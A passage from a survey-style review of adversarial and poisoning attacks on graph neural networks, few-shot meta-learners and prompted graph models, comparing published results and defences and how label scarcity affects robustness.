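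Other attacks also did more harm on the smaller set of labels. With a 5% budget on Cora, the projected gradient attack caused a drop of 3.6 points with 248 labels and 11.1 points with 140, while a simpler gradient attack caused drops of 3.2 and 10.1 points. The attacks may be easier to notice, though, because they add so many edges to the labelled nodes that those nodes have visibly more neighbours than the rest.

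### About four labels per class

Even the lowest label rate in the main experiment gives each class on Cora about 35 labels, far more than in few-shot learning. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels*, went much lower. They labelled 1% of the nodes on three citation graphs, which leaves about four labels per class on Cora. On Pubmed they labelled 10%. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary GCN:

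| Graph | Label rate | Clean | Random changes to 30% of edges | Metattack, 15% of edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 26.8% |
| Cora-ML | 1% | 72.4% | 62.3% | 13.2% |
| Citeseer | 1% | 64.8% | 57.0% | 26.6% |
| Pubmed | 10% | 85.9% | 80.5% | 73.7% |

Twice as many random changes did far less harm than Metattack, so the model was not simply fragile. On Cora-ML, Metattack pushed accuracy slightly below the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven equally sized classes.

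Li and colleagues measured drops of 17.2 points on Cora and 13.0 on Citeseer with the same 15% budget but 10% of the nodes labelled. The drops at 1% were 38.7 and 38.2. The two groups may have used different test nodes and settings, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. At 1%, however, the attacker could make about 30 changes per labelled node on Cora, so the comparison again can't separate the effect of scarce labels from that of the budget's size.

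Dai and colleagues varied the label rate on Cora from 1% to 6%. Accuracy rose with the label rate on both the clean graph and the one attacked by Metattack. That alone doesn't show that the model became more robust, since accuracy under attack can rise even if the attack still lowers accuracy by just as many points.

The analysis does suggest another reason why label scarcity might matter. In a two-layer GCN, only nodes within two steps of a labelled node take part in training, so with fewer labels, a smaller part of the graph determines the weights. With 1% of Citeseer's nodes labelled, about 80% of the nodes take no part. At label rates above 10%, most nodes take part on all three graphs with sparse labels.

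These results are from 2022 and 2023, and there seems to be no comparable experiment from 2025 or 2026 with newer attacks. In 2026, Gosch and colleagues discussed sparse labels as an obstacle to proving robustness, but they didn't vary the number of labels under attack. Both Li and colleagues and Dai and colleagues changed only edges, so their results don't test the prediction that label scarcity makes no difference when an attacker can flip a fixed share of the labels.

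### More labels or better-placed ones

Attacks on single nodes depend less clearly on the number of labels. In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) ran Nettack against GCNs trained on 10% to 30% of the nodes. They measured how many changes the attacker needs, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

They also tried two ways of choosing the 10% of nodes to label. One picks the nodes in each class that have the most neighbours. The other, GreedyCover, repeatedly picks the node with the most neighbours that still have few or no labelled neighbours, so that the labels cover as much of the graph as possible.

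The table covers attacks that changed only edges and only through the target's neighbours. Each value is an average over five trials:

| Graph | Share of targets misclassified | Random 10% | Random 15% | Random 20% | Random 25% | Random 30% | Most neighbours, 10% | GreedyCover, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 50% | 3.4 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| | 80% | 12.5 | 19.8 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.9 |
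| Cora | 50% | 5.2 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| | 80% | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 29.3 | 17.0 |

Labelling more nodes at random made attacks somewhat harder, but not reliably. In every row, the attacker needed 19% to 97% more changes when 30% of the nodes were labelled than when 10% were, but the number went up and down in between. Labelling the nodes with the most neighbours worked better than random labelling, with a third as many labels. On Citeseer, the attacker then needed 41 changes to defeat 80% of the targets, compared with 15 when the defender labelled 30% of the nodes at random. The averages are uncertain, however. For example, the Cora average of 29.3 has a standard error of 6.4.

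Well-placed labels give each test node more labelled neighbours, but this explains only part of the benefit. On Citeseer, test nodes had about 0.8 labelled neighbours on average under both methods. Labelling 20% to 25% of the nodes at random gave the same average but much less protection.

Neither method worked on every dataset. On PolBlogs, where Miller and colleagues set the attacker an easier goal, labelling the nodes with the most neighbours made half the targets vulnerable after fewer than one change on average, compared with at least 20 when the labelled nodes were chosen at random. GreedyCover was much more robust on PolBlogs, but it lowered the model's average F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from about 0.95 to 0.91 before any attack.

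*Complex Network Effects on the Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks* (Miller, Chan and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) repeated the comparison with more attacks and eight kinds of classifier. It again found that labelling more randomly selected nodes did not consistently help and sometimes made the model slightly easier to attack. Random selection consistently beat GreedyCover's 10% only on Cora, with 30% of the nodes labelled. On Pubmed, random selection of 10% was better than either of the other methods.

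In simulated graphs, careful placement helped less when linked nodes were less likely to share a class or when the features better predicted that class. It also helped less when the attacker could change the target's own edges. Miller and colleagues found that one or two changes were often enough to cause a misclassification in that case.

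## Attacks on meta-learners for images

With 1% of its nodes labelled, Cora still has about four labels per class. A meta-learner often has one or five per class, so attacking one tests more directly how far a single bad example can mislead a model. Several research groups have tested this on images, where the attacker changes pixels instead of edges.

### Two ways to use a support set

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) treats the support set as a tiny training set. It starts from weights $\theta$ learned over many earlier tasks and takes a few gradient steps on the support loss:

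$$\phi_0=\theta,\qquad \phi_j=\phi_{j-1}-\alpha\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{support}}(\phi_{j-1})$$

During meta-training, the model classifies each task's query examples with the adapted weights, and the learner updates $\theta$ to lower the query loss. A few steps from $\theta$ are then enough to adapt to a new task.

A meta-learner's learned starting point dampens an attack on its support examples, but less with each gradient step. Suppose a model has to estimate the average feature of a class. It starts from a learned value of 4, and its five support examples average 6. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance, so the estimate moves to 5, then 5.5, then 5.75. If an attacker raises one of the five examples by 10, their average becomes 8 and the estimates become 6, 7 and 7.5. The attack shifts the estimate by 1 after one step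 and by 1.75 after three, but never by more than 2, which is the change in the average.

A prototypical network takes no gradient steps on a new task. Its encoder $g$, which turns an image into a list of features, stays fixed. The network represents each class by the mean of its K support images and assigns a query to the nearest mean:

$$e_c=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}g(x_i^c),\qquad \hat y=\arg\min_c\ \text{dist}\big(g(x),e_c\big)$$

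This is the class-mean classifier with a learned encoder in front, so one changed image moves its class mean by $1/K$ of the distance its own features move. The attacker controls only the pixels, so the damage depends on how far a pixel change too small for a person to notice can move the features.

### Where an attacker can enter

An attacker who poisoned the meta-training tasks would distort $\theta$ or $g$, which would affect every later task. But these tasks come from a large pool of labelled images. For example, the photograph collection miniImageNet has 64 training classes with 600 images each. The experiments described here attack the model after meta-training and leave that pool unaltered.

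At that stage the attacker can change either a query or the support set. If $A(S)$ stands for the weights after adaptation to the support set $S$, the two attacks are

$$\text{query: }\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{A(S)}(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\quad \text{support set: }\ \max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L\big(f_{A(S+\delta)}(x),y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels, which the attacker must keep within a set limit. A query attack is an evasion attack and affects one prediction. A support-set attack is a poisoning attack and can affect every query that follows.

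Ordinary meta-learners have no resistance to query attacks. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, tested prototypical networks and two other methods on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Clean accuracy ranged from 43% to 84%. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 0.00% for every method on both datasets, with either one or five support images per class. Because every score was zero, these results can't show whether having fewer support images makes a model weaker.

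### Poisoning without seeing the queries

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the support set in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*. Their attacker knows the trained weights and the adaptation procedure and may change a few support images, but cannot see the queries. The attacker therefore replaces the query loss with the loss on the clean support images, aiming to make the adapted model misclassify them.

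For a given choice of images to change, the attacker repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Adapt the meta-learner to the current support set.
2. Calculate the adapted model's loss on the clean support images.
3. Differentiate through the adaptation steps and move each pixel slightly in the direction that raises this loss, without exceeding the pixel limit.

The attacker chooses images one at a time, trying each candidate and keeping the one that raises the loss most. It computes the gradient as Metattack does, but through a few adaptation steps instead of a full training run.

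Xu and colleagues tested MAML on 100 tasks with five classes and five support images per class, 25 in all. They used miniImageNet, with a pixel limit of 8/255, and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, with a limit of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On miniImageNet they kept only tasks on which the clean model scored above 55%. These were the accuracies:

| Poisoned images out of 25 | miniImageNet, 1 step | miniImageNet, 5 steps | miniImageNet, 10 steps | Omniglot, 1 step | Omniglot, 10 steps |
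|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 (4%) | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 (8%) | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 (20%) | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| 10 (40%) | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% | 61.4% | 62.4% |

One poisoned image lowered the miniImageNet model's accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points. Random noise within the same pixel limit, added to ten images, lowered it by only about one point, so the model was not fragile in general. With ten poisoned images, the model did worse than one that started from random weights (23.4% to 27.5%), so the attack cancelled the whole benefit of meta-training. On Omniglot, where the classes are easier to tell apart, one poisoned image did little harm.

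More adaptation steps made the miniImageNet model harder to attack, the opposite of what the averaging example predicts. Xu and colleagues called this intriguing but did not explain it. The reason may be that planning through ten steps is harder for the attacker than planning through one. On Omniglot, the number of steps made hardly any difference.

Because every task had five shots, the number of poisoned images and their share of the support set rose together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In a five-class, one-shot task, a single image is 20% of the support set, the same share as five out of 25. If only the share mattered, one image would do as much harm there as five did here, between 26 and 38 points on miniImageNet. That figure is an extrapolation and may not hold, since a one-shot model starts from a lower clean accuracy.

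In another test, an attacker tried to make the model fail on one class. Changing all five support images of that class cut MAML's accuracy on it to around 10%. Changing only the images of a different class also lowered accuracy on the target class, particularly when MAML took a single step. MAML can be vulnerable to this because all classes share the weights that it adapts. Against prototypical networks on Omniglot, poisoning the target class worked well but poisoning another class had almost no effect. These networks compute each class mean only from that class's images, although moving one mean can in principle still capture queries from a neighbouring class.

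### Support images optimised together

An attacker who has some labelled queries can use the query loss directly. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) used such queries to optimise a set of support images together through the adaptation step. They described the images as colluding because each one's effect depends on the others. They then measured accuracy on up to 50 new query sets per task.

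The comparison was a "swap" attack that needs less computation. The attacker adapts the model to the clean support set, changes query images until the model misclassifies them, and then puts these images into the support set with their correct labels. This procedure does not account for how the model adapts.

The victim was Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner that adjusts its encoder to each task and then classifies by distance, much like a prototypical network. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines several image collections, and had up to 500 support images. The attacker changed 20% of the images in each class, and each pixel by up to about 5% of its range:

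| Images | Clean accuracy | After swap attack | After joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | 71.4% | 50.6% | 8.9% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 25.0% | 7.7% |

Across the ten collections tested, the joint attack lowered accuracy by an average of 44 points and the swap attack by 14. This is strong evidence that planning through the adaptation step matters when the attacker knows the model. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scarce labels, because the attack also worked on support sets with hundreds of images.

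The advantage disappeared when the attacker didn't know the model. Oldewage and colleagues planned attacks on one version of Simple CNAPs and used the same images against another version with a slightly different encoder. Both encoders had learned from the same data. The results below are for CIFAR-100, with pixel changes of up to 30% of the range:

| Share of support set poisoned | Victim | Clean accuracy | After swap attack | After joint attack |
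|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Known model | 54.2% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| | Other encoder | 39.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| 50% | Known model | 54.5% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| | Other encoder | 40.1% | 29.9% | 28.9% |
| 20% | Known model | 68.8% | 44.6% | 32.4% |
| | Other encoder | 55.1% | 48.4% | 51.7% |

The 20% rows come from an experiment with different settings and a much higher clean accuracy, so only the 50% and 100% rows are directly comparable. Halving the poisoned share barely helped the defender when the attacker knew the model, but it cut the joint attack's damage from 29 points to 11 against the other encoder, which the attacker didn't know.

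Oldewage and colleagues suspected that the joint attack fitted one encoder too closely. They tried starting from swapped images, varying the clean images during the attack, and switching parts of the encoder off at random. None of these made the joint attack clearly better than the swap attack on a new encoder. Relabelling the support images with the victim's own predictions helped more, lowering accuracy from 43.9% to 19.2%, but it helped the swap attack almost as much and requires access to those predictions. They concluded that poor transfer prevents the joint attack from being used in practice. The swap attack remains a threat, because poisoning half the support set still lowered an unfamiliar model's accuracy by about ten points.

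These experiments used small networks trained for few-shot tasks. Newer systems often take their features from a large pre-trained model instead. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) tested prototypical networks and a linear classifier on features from two such models, CLIP and DINOv2, and found that neither was robust to poisoned support images.

### Training on attacked queries

The usual way to make an image classifier robust is adversarial training, which replaces training images with attacked ones. Goldblum and colleagues adapted it to meta-learning under the name adversarial querying. In each meta-training task, the model adapts to clean support images, the defender attacks the query images, and the learner then lowers its loss on the attacked queries:

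$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f_{A(\theta,S)}(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

On five-shot miniImageNet, this raised the accuracy of R2-D2, a meta-learner that fits a ridge regression to the support features, from 0% to 31.5% on attacked queries. Its accuracy on clean queries fell from 73.0% to 57.9%. An encoder trained with ordinary adversarial training scored lower on both, with 39.1% on clean queries and 25.3% on attacked ones.

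They left the support images clean for several reasons. The query loss measures what they wanted to improve, accuracy on attacked test images. Attacking the support images too would double the number of attacks to compute in training and could slow adaptation for every later user. It also improved accuracy only on one-shot miniImageNet, by about one percentage point. With five shots on miniImageNet, MAML scored 23.1% on attacked queries after training with attacked queries alone, and 22.6% after training with both. On Omniglot the scores were 95.9% and 77.7%, although the second rose to 95.7% when the model also adapted to attacked support images at test time.

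These reasons concern attacks on queries and don't imply that the support set is safe. None of the accuracies measure resistance to a poisoned support set. In *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2021) proposed another form of adversarial training and reported that it significantly improved robustness to both kinds of attack.

Goldblum and colleagues also varied the number of shots, which gives a direct if limited comparison for query attacks:

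| Model | Dataset | 1 shot: clean, attacked | Drop | 5 shots: clean, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML, undefended | Omniglot | 91.5%, 68.5% | 23.0 | 97.1%, 82.3% | 14.8 |
| Prototypical network, adversarial querying | CIFAR-FS | 42.3%, 26.5% | 15.9 | 63.5%, 40.1% | 23.4 |
| | miniImageNet | 33.3%, 17.7% | 15.6 | 52.0%, 28.0% | 24.1 |

On Omniglot, the one-shot model lost more accuracy. On the two harder datasets it lost fewer percentage points, but only because its clean accuracy was lower. As a share of clean accuracy, the losses there were almost equal, at 37% for both numbers of shots on CIFAR-FS and 47% and 46% on miniImageNet. A query attack does not change the support set, so extra support images help only by producing a better classifier.

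### Detecting and outvoting poisoned images

In *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2021) found that poisoned support images were more consistent with one another than clean ones. Their attacker changed all five support images of one class so that the model would misclassify new images of it, whatever the other classes in the task were. When a prototypical network used some poisoned miniImageNet images to classify others from the same class, it was right at least 99% of the time, compared with 68% for clean images. A defence that checked only for consistency would therefore accept the poisoned set.

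Their detector instead tests whether this agreement holds after a small alteration. It sets one of the five images aside and filters the other four, which serve as the support set, for example by compressing and reconstructing them with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. If the class scores for the fifth image change a lot, the detector flags the whole set. Filtering hardly alters the features of clean images, but it disrupts the carefully chosen pixel changes of an attack.

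Tan and colleagues measured detection success by the chance that a poisoned set gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, which is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. On miniImageNet with a relation network, which learns its own measure of similarity, this chance was 0.999 for one attack and 0.979 for another. It fell to 0.451 and 0.723 when they counted only changed predictions rather than changes in the scores.

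Detection became less reliable when the attacker poisoned only one of the five images, because the defender sometimes sets aside that image and the filter is never applied to it. The attack was also less effective in this case, which partly makes up for the weaker detection. With one shot, the method can't work, because setting aside the only image leaves nothing to classify it with. An attacker who knows the filter could try to design pixel changes that survive it.

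Wang and colleagues' classifier, FCert, doesn't need to find the poisoned images. It measures the distance from the query to every support image of a class, discards the $K'$ largest and $K'$ smallest distances, and averages the rest. Suppose the distances to five images of the right class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and those to a wrong class are 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. With $K'=2$, only the middle distances, 3 and 8, remain. An attacker who replaces two images in each class with any images they choose can raise the 3 to at most 5 and lower the 8 to at least 6, so the prediction can't change.

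This works only while clean images form a majority in each class. The guarantee can cover at most $\lfloor (K-1)/2\rfloor$ poisoned images per class, and only when the clean distances are far enough apart:

| Support images per class | Most poisoned images covered | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 20 | 9 | 45% |

Having few examples therefore makes defense harder here, even when the attacker's budget is set as a share of those examples. If a class has only one support image, there are no others to offset its influence, and comparing examples within the class can't show whether it is genuine.

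### What changes on a graph

The basic attack also applies to graphs. A graph meta-learner adapts to a few labelled examples too, so an attacker who knows the model can differentiate through the adaptation to look for the most harmful changes. However, the attacker has to convert the gradient into discrete edge flips, as Metattack does.

The count of poisoned examples is harder to carry over to graphs. Changing one photograph doesn't alter the others, but support nodes get part of their features from their neighbours. Suppose a two-class, one-shot task has two support nodes without neighbours, P with features (1, 0) and Q with features (0, 1). If the attacker links them and the model averages each node with its neighbours, both become (0.5, 0.5), so a single edge poisons the entire support set and makes the classes impossible to separate. FCert's guarantee limits the number of poisoned examples,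 so it wouldn't directly limit the number of edges an attacker may change. Tan and colleagues' detector would also have trouble on a graph, since the node set aside and the nodes used to classify it may share the same false neighbours.

Xu and colleagues' attacker could not use the queries because they arrived later as separate images. In a transductive graph task, the attacker can see the query nodes, guess their classes and target them directly. But edges meant to distort support nodes can also change nearby query nodes, which may undo part of the damage, as Li and colleagues found for training and test nodes on Cora.

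## Graph meta-learners and prompted graph models under attack

An attacker can corrupt a support example in a graph by changing the edges around it, without altering the example itself. Since 2021, researchers have tested several few-shot graph models on altered graphs or with false labels. Only some chose the changes to do as much harm as possible, and their results don't settle whether a model given one example per class is easier to manipulate than a model given five.

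### How a graph meta-learner handles new classes

Two well-known graph meta-learners adapt the image methods to graphs. Meta-GNN (2019) applies MAML to a GNN. GPN (2020) extends prototypical networks. It also takes the importance of each node into account, as Ding, Wang and colleagues explain in *Robust Graph Meta-learning for Weakly-supervised Few-shot Node Classification* (2021).

Meta-GNN learns its starting weights from tasks drawn from classes with many labelled nodes. It then adapts to new classes by taking a few gradient steps on their few labelled nodes, as MAML does with images.

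Sadeghi and Giannakis, in *Robust Meta-Learning over Graphs with Graph Neural Networks*, write the adaptation step in a general form:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal L(\phi;S)+\mu\,\|\phi-\theta\|^2$$

$S$ is the support set, $\theta$ holds what the model learned from earlier tasks, and $\mu$ sets how closely the adapted weights $\phi$ must stay to it. For example, suppose $\phi$ is a single number, the estimated mean feature of a class, and the loss is the sum of its squared distances to K support nodes. The solution is then

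$$\phi^*=\frac{\sum_i x_i+\mu\theta}{K+\mu}$$

With $\mu=2$, the estimate shifts by these amounts:

| Support nodes per class | One support node moves by 10 | The starting point moves by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Without the starting point, moving the only support node by 10 would shift the estimate by the full 10. Earlier learning therefore protects the model most in one-shot tasks. But an attacker who corrupts that learning also does the most harm in these tasks, because the model has little else to rely on.

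In a network like GPN, a support node's influence on its class's representation depends on its importance weight. If three support nodes have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, moving the first by 10 shifts the representation by 6, compared with 3.3 if all three counted equally. An attacker who knows the weights would target the first node. If the weights also depended on a node's number of links, the attacker could raise a node's weight by adding edges to it.

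### How a prompt adapts a frozen encoder

A prompted model starts from a GNN encoder that has already learned from a graph without labels, for example by reconstructing parts of the graph that the designers had hidden. The encoder's weights then stay frozen. The simplest kind of prompt, known as GPF, is one vector $p$ that the model adds to the features of every node. Training adjusts only this vector and a small classifier $h$:

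$$\min_{p,\,h}\ \sum_{v\in S}\mathcal L\Big(h\big(F(X+\mathbf 1p^\top,A)_v\big),\,y_v\Big)$$

$F$ is the frozen encoder, and $\mathbf 1p^\top$ repeats the prompt once for each node.

Suppose the frozen model puts the boundary between two classes at 5, and the prompt can only add the same amount to every node. In a one-shot task, the class A support node is at 2 and the class B support node is at 6. The best prompt adds 1, which puts the boundary midway between them. If false edges move the class A node to 5, the best prompt instead subtracts 0.5, and a class B query at 5.2 ends up at 4.7, on the wrong side. If each class had five support nodes at its original position and the attack moved only one class A node to 5, the prompt would still add 0.7, and the query would end up at 5.9, on the correct side.

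Prompts have far fewer parameters than the encoder, but still many more than there are labels. On Cora, a single prompt vector has 1,433 entries, one for each feature, while a one-shot task with all seven classes provides seven labels. The prompt therefore has more than enough parameters to fit a corrupted support node.

### Where an attacker can enter

Changing edges around the support nodes distorts what the model learns about the new classes, so it can affect every query. Changes around a query node mainly affect that query and its neighbours. Changes to edges in the graph used for meta-training or pre-training distort the starting weights or the encoder, and so affect every later task. An attack on pre-training doesn't require any labels.

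The encoder is often trained on the same graph that supplies the support and query nodes, so a false edge between a support node and a query node may have distorted the encoder during training.

If an attacker may change a fixed share of the edges, the number of changes allowed per labelled node rises as the number of labels falls, as in ordinary training with sparse labels. On Cora, a 10% budget allows about 264 edge changes per support node in a 2-way 1-shot task and about 53 in a 2-way 5-shot task.

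### Metattack and Nettack against meta-learners

Wang, Cao and colleagues, in *Robust Graph Meta-Learning via Manifold Calibration with Proxy Subgraphs*, tested optimised edge attacks on graph meta-learners in 2023. They used 2-way tasks on Cora, Citeseer and Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together. Metattack changed 10% of the edges, and Nettack attacked 20% of the nodes. For comparison, a random attack similar to DICE changed 20% of each node's edges. These were the accuracies of a GCN trained with MAML:

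| Graph | Shots | Random changes | Metattack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 61.2% | 60.1% | 52.1% |
| | 5 | 66.8% | 64.4% | 58.9% |
| Citeseer | 1 | 55.4% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| | 5 | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Amazon Photo | 1 | 57.2% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
| | 5 | 63.4% | 59.1% | 57.9% |

Under Nettack, the one-shot models were barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. This doesn't show that one-shot models are easier to attack, because the comparison doesn't include accuracy on the clean graph. The one-shot models may have been inaccurate before the attack. Wang, Cao and colleagues also don't state which model the attacker used to plan the changes, so a stronger attack may be possible.

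The random attack can roughly substitute for the missing baseline. Accuracy under Nettack was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower than under random changes with one shot, and 3.3 to 7.9 points lower with five. The gap was larger with one shot on every graph, but only by 1.0 to 1.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Under Metattack, the gap was larger with one shot on Citeseer and Amazon Photo, and smaller on Cora.

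To explain the damage, they measure how much the representations of linked nodes differ. A simplified version of this measure adds up the squared differences across all edges. If every node in class A is represented by 0 and every node in class B by 10, an edge within a class adds nothing to the total, while a false edge between the classes adds 100. They call a graph with large differences between linked nodes "rugged" and argue that a meta-learner trained on it learns a starting point that transfers poorly.

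The Pro-MC defence calculates two representations of each node. One averages the node with all its neighbours, and the other gives dissimilar neighbours less weight or none. The second alone could weaken or discard useful links, because two linked papers on the same subject can use quite different words. A small network therefore produces a third representation that lies between the other two.

Pro-MC beat the plain meta-learner in all 18 combinations of graph, attack and number of shots, by 1.6 to 8.1 points. The gains were about as large under random changes (2.8 to 7.3 points) as under Nettack (1.6 to 8.1), so some of the improvement may come from a better classifier in general. Results on the clean graphs would have shown whether it does.

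They also prove an upper limit on Pro-MC's expected error. Two of its terms matter here:

$$\text{error}\ \le\ \dots+D(\text{smooth},\text{noisy})+\sqrt{\frac{(b-a)^2\ln(4/\delta)}{2kmn}}$$

$D$ measures the gap between the smoothed and the noisy representations. In the last term, $k$ is the number of shots, $m$ the number of classes in a task and $n$ the number of training tasks. The model's outputs lie between $a$ and $b$, and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Going from one shot to five reduces the last term by a factor of 2.2 but does not change $D$. The formula therefore adds the effects of noise and scarcity rather than multiplying them. Because this is only an upper limit, real attacks may still do more harm when there are fewer shots, but the theory gives no reason to expect this.

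### Wrong labels and adversarial features in training

Ding and colleagues studied wrong labels in 2021. They assume that the plentiful labels of the training classes come from crowd workers or automatic tools and contain many errors, while the few labels of the new classes are correct. These errors are label noise rather than an attack, because nobody chooses them to do harm.

Their method, Meta-GIN, draws several training tasks with the same classes and merges nodes that carry the same label. It gives each node a confidence score $s_i$, which depends partly on how far the node lies from the group's average, and then calculates a weighted mean of the representations $z_i$:

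$$c=\frac{\sum_i s_i z_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Suppose five nodes are labelled A. Four are correctly labelled and lie at 0, and the fifth is mislabelled and lies at 10. Their unweighted mean is 2. If the correct nodes each get a confidence of 0.9 and the mislabelled one gets 0.1, the confidence-weighted mean is 0.27.

Ding and colleagues report that Meta-GIN outperformed earlier graph meta-learners under this kind of noise. But a deliberate attacker could make the errors harder to find. If three of the five nodes are false and all lie at 10, while the correct pair averages 0, the overall average is 6, which is closer to the false nodes than to the correct ones. The method also needs several nodes with the same label to compare, which a one-shot support set can't provide.

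Sadeghi and Giannakis use "robust" in a different sense, since their aim is to stop the model from overfitting to a few examples. During adaptation, their model takes a gradient step on the support examples, alters the features of those examples to raise the loss, and takes another step on the altered versions with the same labels. They also occasionally adjust the starting weights so that small changes to those weights don't raise the loss much. Goldblum and colleagues had found that attacking support images in training hardly improved resistance to attacked queries.

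They tested only clean accuracy. Their base model was SGC, a linearised GCN:

| Model | Cora, 1 shot | Cora, 3 shots | Citeseer, 1 shot | Citeseer, 3 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGC without meta-learning | 61.6% | 75.7% | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| SGC with MAML | 56.1% | 71.0% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| Their method | 67.3% | 69.0% | 70.6% | 85.3% |

Sadeghi and Giannakis claim the best accuracy on both graphs, but their method did worse than both others with three shots on Cora. Its accuracy gains in other settings don't show whether it can resist an attacker. Training on small feature changes might not help against false edges, since one edge can greatly change a node's averaged features.

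### Prompted models on graphs with false edges

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Geometric Integrity in Graph Prompting via Measure-Constrained Optimal Transport*, compared one-shot and five-shot prompting on clean and altered graphs. Their method, MINT, gives each node its own mixture of prompts from a bank, while ensuring that the graph as a whole uses every prompt equally. It also links nodes with similar features and combines these links with the original graph.

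They added edges between nodes of different classes, at a ratio of 0.8, but describe no search for the most harmful ones. The results are therefore about heavy noise rather than an optimised attack. DAPrompt is another prompting method, and Texas and Wisconsin are small networks of university web pages:

| Graph | Method | 1 shot: clean, altered | Drop in points (share of clean accuracy) | 5 shots: clean, altered | Drop in points (share of clean accuracy) |
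|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GPF | 51.4%, 27.4% | 24.0 (47%) | 69.5%, 41.8% | 27.7 (40%) |
| | DAPrompt | 37.0%, 21.1% | 15.9 (43%) | 50.8%, 38.8% | 12.0 (24%) |
| | MINT | 53.5%, 37.1% | 16.3 (31%) | 73.3%, 49.1% | 24.2 (33%) |
| Texas | GPF | 41.2%, 30.4% | 10.8 (26%) | 50.5%, 44.6% | 6.0 (12%) |
| | DAPrompt | 36.2%, 20.1% | 16.1 (44%) | 43.3%, 26.4% | 16.9 (39%) |
| | MINT | 53.4%, 46.3% | 7.1 (13%) | 64.4%, 56.7% | 7.6 (12%) |
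| Wisconsin | GPF | 32.9%, 26.4% | 6.5 (20%) | 38.4%, 36.8% | 1.6 (4%) |
| | DAPrompt | 37.1%, 20.9% | 16.2 (44%) | 42.0%, 30.6% | 11.4 (27%) |
| | MINT | 66.2%, 65.3% | 0.9 (1%) | 80.0%, 77.1% | 3.0 (4%) |

With one shot, DAPrompt lost more than 40% of its accuracy on each of the three graphs. One-shot models lost a larger share of their clean accuracy in seven of the nine comparisons but more percentage points in only four, so whether they were more fragile in general depends on the measure. DAPrompt's one-shot accuracy on Texas and Wisconsin fell to about 20%, the level expected from guessing among five equally common classes, so it had little room to fall further.

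The one-shot results are also uncertain. MINT's clean accuracy on Texas had a standard deviation of 20 points over 30 trials, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points. That is far more than the half-point difference between its two accuracy drops on that graph.

False edges harmed both GPF and MINT less on Texas and Wisconsin than on Cora, probably because most edges in Texas and Wisconsin already join nodes of different classes. Only 11% of the edges in Texas and 20% of those in Wisconsin link nodes of the same class, compared with 81% in Cora. With five shots, GPF even improved from 38.4% to 47.4% on Wisconsin when the researchers removed edges.

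MINT's resistance on Wisconsin seems to come mostly from its extra links. Without them, its clean one-shot accuracy was only 36.0%. The links depend on node features, so false edges don't change which nodes the links connect, but an attacker could target the features instead. When Wang, Wang and colleagues masked features at the same ratio, MINT's one-shot accuracy on Wisconsin fell from 66.2% to 26.7%, slightly below GPF's 26.8%.

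The prompt bank could be another weak point. A separate test altered the trained model so that nearly all nodes used a single prompt. Accuracy fell by 6 points on Cora, 30 on Texas and 22 on Wisconsin. Retraining recovered much of the loss on Cora and Wisconsin, and left Texas about 5 points down. An attacker who could steer nodes towards one prompt by changing the graph might do similar damage, but this test changed the model directly.

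### Optimised attacks on prompted models

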